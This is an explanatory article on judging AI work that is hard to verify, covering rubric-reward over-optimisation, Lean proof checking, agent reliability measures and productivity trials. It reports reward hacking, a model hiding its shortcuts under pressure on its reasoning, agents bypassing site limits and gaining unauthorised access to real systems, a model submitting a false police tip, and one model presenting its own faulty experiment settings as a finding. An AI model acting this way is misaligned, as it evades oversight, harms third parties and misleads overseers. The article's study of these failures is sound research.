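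*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports over-optimisation during rubric training. Every 20 training steps, two judges graded the model's answers to medical questions from a different dataset. One was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training rewards. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much and had no role in the training.

Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge may be too strict or too generous, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the training judge's rose.

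Yang and colleagues then left a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step, so that no single trick would always raise the reward. With about half the criteria left out, the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so the method mainly slowed the later decline.

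Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given better scores than these late averages. But to find the peak, a developer needs a measure more reliable than the training reward. Periodic grading by experts could provide one, since it requires far fewer judgments than grading every training attempt. Mahmoud and colleagues found the approximate peak without outside graders by measuring how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when it could read the rubric.

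Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Under such pressure, a model can earn more reward by no longer mentioning its shortcuts, even if it still takes them.

During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

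Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the fall. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking often comes from compressing a complicated goal into one number. Rubrics break the goal into parts, which makes it easier to see what the judge rewarded. But training still uses the total score, and a model can find shortcuts that raise it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length among the known shortcuts.

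### Waiting for the outcome

Some work that is hard to judge today will be easier to judge later. For example, a strategy memo may predict that a rival will cut its price, and within a year it will be clear whether that happened. A developer can then reward the model for a correct prediction, so nobody has to judge how persuasive the memo was.

Forecasts suit this kind of training because there are scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. One is the squared error:

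penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A model that forecasts 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that forecasts 90% averages 0.25. A model therefore does best by giving the true probability, even though nobody can tell from one event whether 70% was right.

Developers can avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after the model's training data ends. They then have to keep the answers from the model, because a single news article in its search results can let it look up the answer instead of forecasting. Past events also can't show what would have happened if a company had followed the model's advice.

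Most outcomes have many causes, so a sound plan can fail and a poor one can succeed. Suppose sound plans for entering a market succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 50%. A developer would need outcomes from about 385 plans of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that enters ten markets a year would take 77 years to produce those 770 outcomes. An AI company could collect outcomes from many customers at once, but their markets and products would differ.

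The outcome may also be a poor measure of the agent's work. A software maintainer's decision to merge a patch is a delayed outcome that developers could easily collect, but only about a third of the rejections in the study of agents' pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Training on all the rejections would often penalise patches when the agent had not clearly failed.

Asking users a few weeks later how the advice worked out would give developers more data, but some users won't reply, and others won't have followed the advice. Users may also credit the advice with a success that would have happened anyway. If the reward is based on users' reported satisfaction, a model could earn it by recommending easy goals.

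Delayed outcomes are most useful for training when the work involves many similar predictions with clear results within weeks or months. They are much less useful for a one-off strategy or a new research programme. Experts may still disagree after several years about whether a research programme was worthwhile, in which case there is no agreed outcome to train on.

### Turning the task into a checkable one

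Research-level proofs written in ordinary mathematical language are hard to verify. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and noted that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct. Experts judged another attempt wrong, although OpenAI had been confident in it.

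If a model writes a proof in Lean, a program can check every step, and training can reward the model when the proof passes. Mathematicians and AI systems have already formalised some very long arguments. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives Fermat's Last Theorem and the forced Navier–Stokes blowup as examples of theorems with formal proofs.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that covers all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

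People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. Making the formal statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a valid proof of something less than the intended theorem. Training a model to get proofs accepted would also reward it for choosing the weaker statement if it wrote the statement itself.

Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

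Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. An AI-generated proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Physicists faced the same problem in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem.

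Five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the result. They spent the first weeks checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explained that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

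They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean cannot check this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea first. Someone has to read the earlier papers and judge how much the new proof draws on them.

The Lean check still saved the reviewers a lot of work, because they could focus on the statement and the credit instead of checking every step. Translating a task into a checkable form works best when people can define success exactly, as in mathematics or software with a precise specification.

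Training on automatic checks can also work for parts of a less precise task. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that agents could divide a problem into smaller ones that are easier to check, or write their own tests from a request in ordinary language. For a strategy memo on whether a company should enter a market, a program could check the arithmetic and whether each quoted figure matches its source. But no formal statement can define the right recommendation, so a model trained only on those checks could write memos with accurate figures and bad recommendations.

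### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers may not need a reward for every kind of work, because a model that learns to find mistakes in its mathematics might also get better at finding weak arguments in a memo. *Rethinking Verifiability* describes one way this could happen. During training, a program checks the model's answers against an answer key and rewards correct ones. This trains the model to recognise when its reasoning is going wrong and try something else, which it can still do without a key.

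Some evidence suggests that skills carry over between subjects. Gunjal and colleagues cite General-Reasoner, a project that trained models on 200,000 questions from fields such as physics, finance and policy and reported a ten-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. But questions with answer keys are easy to check, so this is weak evidence that such training would help models write a good strategy memo.

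Recent models have also improved at work that is hard to check. Todd's examples of philosophical arguments and legal work, along with OpenAI's written research proofs, fit the idea that skills carry over from checkable tasks. But these examples can't show how much training on checkable tasks contributed, because developers also train models on human feedback and ever larger amounts of text.

Other evidence suggests that carry-over is limited, even between closely related skills. Claude Opus 4 had a higher test score, but METR's maintainers accepted its work hardly any more often. In the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of criteria met rose by 14.9 percentage points for content to include but fell by 2.0 points for avoiding errors and other faults. Both kinds of criteria applied to the same answers, so a general improvement in medical advice should have raised both shares.

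*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that combined automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone. This suggests that training on the checkable questions did not teach the model everything it needed for the open-ended ones, but it doesn't show whether any of that training carried over.

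In a more direct test, developers would train one copy of a model on mathematics and programming and leave a second copy unchanged. Experts would then compare the two copies' strategy memos without knowing which copy wrote each one. A third copy, trained for just as long on ordinary text, would help show whether any improvement came from the checkable tasks or simply from more training.

Carry-over could in principle make a model better at any kind of work, including work for which nobody can write a rubric or wait for an outcome. But a developer who relies on it has no training score for that work, so people still have to judge the results to find out whether the model has improved.

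## Why can an agent with a high average score be unreliable?

A benchmark score is an average, and agents with the same average can behave differently. Suppose two agents each score 80%. Agent A solves the same 80% of tasks every time. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any given task on each run. Telling them apart requires running the benchmark more than once.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
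| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Yao and colleagues, who built the customer service benchmark τ-bench, measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate runs. For agent B, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, so B's pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%.

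Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task, and average this over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every task is therefore perfectly consistent. Agent B gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on every task. With few runs per task, the estimate tends to be too high. Over five runs, agent B would score about 0.49 on average, mainly because it would happen to succeed in all five runs on about a third of the tasks, and each of those would count as 1.

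Which agent is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the work. If a program can check it, a user can run B until it succeeds, whereas A will never solve the 20% of tasks it fails. If the answer is a single number, the user can run B five times and take the most common answer, which will be right at least 94% of the time. The user can't take a majority vote of five strategy memos. A is easier to work with for memos, because the user can learn which jobs it fails and stop assigning them to it.

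Real agents fall between the two, like the GPT-5 agent that METR found to be consistent on about two thirds of its longer tasks. Part of the variation arises because a model picks its words partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned off this randomness where the model allowed it, and the agents' results still varied. The remaining causes include tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. One different word early in a task can lead an agent to a different web page.

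### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability q, and any failed step ruins the result. The chance of success is then qⁿ. An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while an agent with a 99.9% rate completes it 90% of the time. A benchmark of short tasks would give these two agents nearly the same score.

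The calculation changes if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, as Greenblatt's agents did with their tests. If an agent makes a mistake at a share e of steps and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its chance of success is:

(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten therefore does as well as one that makes a tenth as many.

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent, which can make an agent more or less reliable. Some mistakes don't affect the result, but an agent that misreads the request at the start can carry out every later step perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. Rabanser and colleagues treat the buildup of errors over long sessions as an open research question. One of their examples is Bing Chat, which sometimes became argumentative or hostile in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length.

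r probably depends on the kind of work. An agent will almost certainly notice a failed test or an error message, but a wrong assumption about a market produces neither.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 12 measures for agents.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main measures |
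|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Variation in outcomes, actions and cost |
| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change slightly | Accuracy with reworded requests, tool faults or new data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration, discrimination and squared error |
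| Safety | Whether it breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of violations |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. A program compares each answer with a stored one. The study used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys. For these, a program checks whether the agent has left the airline's database in the right state.

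Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then changed the conditions:

- GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals.
- Tools failed at random, for example by timing out. The chance of a fault was 20% per call.
- Dates, field names and other formats changed while their meaning stayed the same.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

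Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about the tasks it gets right than the ones it gets wrong.

Suppose two agents each write 100 memos, of which 80 are good. One states 80% confidence in every memo. The other states 95% for 80 memos, of which 76 are good, and 20% for the remaining 20, of which four are good. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a reviewer who has time to read only 20 memos can read the second agent's low-confidence ones and find 16 of its 20 bad memos. With the first agent, the reviewer has to choose at random and will find four bad memos on average.

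Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence ratings would score 0.5 on average. If ties count as half, the first agent in the example scores 0.5 and the second about 0.88.

### What improved

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, gives each agent's results averaged over the two benchmarks. Accuracy has risen steadily with newer models, so comparing the least and most accurate agents gives a rough idea of what has changed. These are the averages for five agents at each end:

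| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 85% | 97% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy kept with reworded requests | 85% | 89% |

Calibration and rule compliance improved a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that AI companies deliberately trained for them, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this. Consistency and discrimination improved much less. The most accurate agent solved 80.0% of tasks but had a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence barely helped identify the tasks it failed.

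The averages don't show how much the results differ between the benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 79.5% accuracy and a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench, but 62.8% and 0.61 on GAIA. Its outcome consistency on τ-bench was 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With five runs per task, that means it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about five to seven of the 26 tasks. The dashboard's averages imply an outcome consistency of about 0.59 on GAIA, so GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on between 40% and 65% of the questions.

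GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable. Discrimination on GAIA has also stagnated, and some of the newest models score lower on discrimination than older ones. This does not seem to be a fixed limit, since the top agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA had a discrimination score of 0.80 and near-perfect calibration, with 68.5% accuracy.

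Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can be reliable more easily on τ-bench than on GAIA because they choose from a small set of actions. A reworded τ-bench request usually leads to the same few steps, and most leading models lost little accuracy when requests were reworded. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start a completely different web search, and several models did much worse after rewording. Some of those losses may also have occurred because GPT-4o dropped a detail that the answer depended on when it reworded the question.

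Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a more capable model can approach a task in more ways. Agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they took.

Most agents scored close to 1 for coping with tool faults, but the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the study's published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, which removes about 90% of the faults. Only about 2% of calls would then return a fault to the agent.

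### How far the findings reach

The study used only two benchmarks and included just 26 airline tasks, so its findings may not hold for agents in general. It also used one scaffold for each benchmark, and a better one might make the same model more consistent, for instance by having it check its work before finishing. The safety results depend on GPT-4o, now an old model, to recognise violations. The figures have also changed. The original consistency formula wrongly scored every task with mixed results as zero, which made agents look more erratic than they were. The team has corrected the formula and blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, such as reading a file in their own directory that contained them.

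The overall reliability score is the easiest part to dispute. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights. It leaves out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The consistency part rewards an agent for taking the same actions in the same order, which helps an auditor but hardly matters to someone who only wants a good report. For brainstorming, an agent that gives the same ideas every time would be worse.

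The reliability score also depends partly on accuracy. Its predictability part is one minus the average squared error of the agent's confidence. If an agent always claims to be certain, this equals its accuracy, so it can raise its reliability score by solving more tasks without getting better at predicting when it will fail. The overall score averages 0.73 for the five least accurate agents and 0.85 for the five most accurate, and about 70% of that difference comes from the predictability part. The other parts together have therefore improved even less than the overall score suggests.

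The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale, because reliability scores started high and had less room to rise. The more accurate group's gap to a perfect score was about 65% smaller for accuracy and 44% smaller for reliability. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by less than it does in the raw scores. The results for consistency and discrimination on GAIA are better evidence because they don't depend on the overall score.

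### Would enough capability solve the problem?

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and its confidence is justified if it always claims to be certain.

The objection is partly right even below 100%, because a high average limits how inconsistent an agent can be. Agent B's pass^5 of 33% is the lowest possible for an agent that averages 80%. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^5 of at least 95%. On any fixed set of tasks, rising accuracy will eventually remove most of the inconsistency.

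Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. Users do something similar when they give a better agent longer and harder jobs. When an agent's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, doubles, the agent becomes more reliable on its old tasks but still fails half of the tasks at its new horizon. A user who always assigns tasks near the horizon will therefore see failures as often as before.

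High accuracy under test conditions also doesn't guarantee high accuracy when a request is worded differently or a database changes its format. Accuracy doesn't measure how severe failures are either. An agent that fails 1% of the time by misnaming a folder is much safer than one that fails 1% of the time by deleting it, but both are 99% accurate.

### Failures that nobody sees

An unreliable agent causes the least trouble when its failures are obvious. If agent B's patch fails a test, the user runs B again and loses a few minutes. One in five of B's strategy memos is bad, but the bad ones look much like the others. El Filali and Bedar argue that a single correct output from an agent "proves nothing", and the user of a memo may not even know whether it was correct.

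Unseen failures also make an agent look better than it is. If 20% of an agent's memos are bad and its users notice a quarter of the bad ones, they see a failure rate of 5%. They may then review its work less closely, and the developer receives no reports of the failures they missed. Discrimination, the agent's ability to tell its good work from its bad work, therefore matters most when the work is hard to verify. Reading every memo carefully takes a lot of time, and the agent's own confidence may be the only indication of which ones need it.

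Some recent incidents show how long a failure can go unnoticed, even at an AI company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

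Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. A grader that checked only whether the model had completed and submitted a form would have counted this run as a success.

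Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence also helps agents finish hard tasks, so a benchmark that counts only completed tasks can reward it. Anthropic is changing its training to make these workarounds less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That prevents more accidents of this kind, but those evaluations can't show how Claude behaves on live websites.

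Bad behaviour that appears in only some runs is easy to miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If every run carried the same 21% risk, a tester would have had a 79% chance of missing the problem with one run and a 31% chance with five. A tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

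These incidents don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In the Mythos 5 test, the model ran with safeguards off and was asked to break into a system, and Anthropic found the other cases by searching its own records. GPT-5.5 kept all the rules in about 94% of τ-bench tasks, but those rules concern refunds, bookings and identity checks, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent will do on an unfamiliar website.

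Even a company with complete records can overlook a serious failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August.

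It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This turned up the same four cases and no others as severe. Such a search is possible because internet access leaves a pattern that a program can look for. To find a wrong assumption in a strategy memo, somebody who knows the market would have to read it.

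## What happens when agents are used for real work?

Somebody has to read an agent's work to find its mistakes, and the time this takes can cancel out the time the agent saves.

### The cost of checking

The formula that Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval also works for other tasks. Suppose a person needs H minutes for a task, checking takes C minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person catches and redoes every failure, and the agent's own working time doesn't matter, the average time is:

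T = C + (1 − p) × H

An agent might succeed 80% of the time on a task that takes a person one hour. If the person checks the agent's work and redoes the task when it fails, a 15-minute check means they spend an average of 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, less than half the time they would need alone. With a 50-minute check, the average is 62 minutes, so they would be better off without the agent. Delegating saves time only if the checking time (C) is less than the agent's success rate times the time the person would need alone (p × H), which is 48 minutes here.

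A better agent doesn't help much if checking is slow. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the average time with the 50-minute check falls to 53 minutes, only seven minutes less than working alone. Even with a perfect agent, the average would be 50 minutes. Hard-to-verify tasks often need long checks, so agents may save little time on them even if they succeed as often as on tasks with automatic tests.

Reviewers also miss failures. Let d be the share of failures that the reviewer catches, and L the time that each missed failure costs later:

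T = C + (1 − p) × (d × H + (1 − d) × L)

If the 15-minute check catches three quarters of the failures and each missed one wastes five hours, the task takes 39 minutes on average. Without the check, it would take 60 minutes on average, as long as doing it by hand. Using the agent with the check no longer saves time over doing the task by hand once a missed failure wastes 12 hours. But if a mistake wastes only ten minutes, as it might in a chart for an internal meeting, skipping the check is the best choice, because the average is then two minutes.

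Both formulas leave out the person's own mistakes, which makes delegation look somewhat worse than it is. Few people know p or C for their own work, which is a bigger problem in practice.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR's first trial of developer speed showed how wrong people's impressions can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The 18 issues in METR's August 2025 patch review came from this trial.

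Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. Counting lines of code or pull requests can make developers look more productive when they have only written longer code or split their work into smaller pull requests. METR's trial avoided this problem because the developers had defined their tasks before the coin flip.

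Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, of 38% to 39%.

The result contrasts with an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues describe. AI made developers in that experiment 56% faster at writing a basic web server that had to pass automatic tests. The developers could see the tests, and the task required no knowledge of an existing project.

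Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The projects were large and complex, and the tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. The slowdown was also greater on tasks the developers knew well.

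Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the developers' time, or about 11 of the 119 minutes in the example, so it was not the only cause of the slowdown. The trial was too small to determine how much each cause contributed, and Becker and colleagues thought the same tools might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. By February 2026, it had concluded that the data were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15%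 cut to a 9% increase, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

The main difficulty was that more developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do about half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

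This kind of selection can hide a benefit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time, but the trial will measure no saving if the developer leaves those three tasks out.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. Some who took part ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long one task had taken. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. A forum analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speedup in METR's data at about 6%, or 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI. But the data don't include the work of developers who stayed away, so no reanalysis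 can measure how AI would have affected their speed.

A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem by giving every participant AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The newer model's improvement therefore carried over to people's work on this task. But the pilot used only one task, and its result was the script's running time, which is easy to measure.

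METR also looked for a speedup inside Anthropic, where its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. The size of that acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

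If the estimate is right, AI is contributing a lot to real research, at least to the research that improves models on well-specified tasks.

### More code, but not much more software

A developer who writes code faster doesn't necessarily help the company release more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, collected by Jellyfish, which tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at firms that had just adopted them with the change over the same period at firms that had not.

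After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks and features rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the finished tasks had become bigger, which a count would miss. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no increase in the predicted time.

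Code review seems to have become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Firms also didn't seem to be producing the same output with far fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, although their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 14%.

The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The comparison is fair only if early and late adopters would have developed in the same way without the tools. But the study covers far more ordinary work than METR's trials.

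Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that the gains from AI shrink on the way from written code to released software. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more work from AI is a poor replacement for human work. If the two start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for output:

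Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × B⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's contribution and B is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A while B stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to do their part. These figures assume a fixed division of labour. The limit would rise if agents could also take over reviews.

Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps on four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Even successful new apps might not raise total usage, because people have limited time for apps and a better one may replace an older one. Still, the finding doesn't suggest that the additional apps met a large unmet demand.

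### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Staff at Epoch AI tested agents on their own jobs, where they already knew what good work looked like. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first attempt, in February, when the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three of his usual tasks:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model, and some features were missing.
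- **Writing an article about survey results.** Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments in total. The final draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
- **Publishing a finished article online.** This usually takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes.

Ho spent C + H on the article, where C in the checking formula is the time he took to read and comment on the drafts and H is the time he took to write the article himself. He gave AI a 5% chance of succeeding at this task by the end of 2026, and a 10% chance for each of the other two tasks.

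Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

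The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Poor work of this kind takes a lot of work to check, because a reader could easily believe the conclusion and would have to look into the experiment's settings to find the mistake.

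The 65% figure doesn't measure how much time the models would save. It also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay low while agents take over more of the work.

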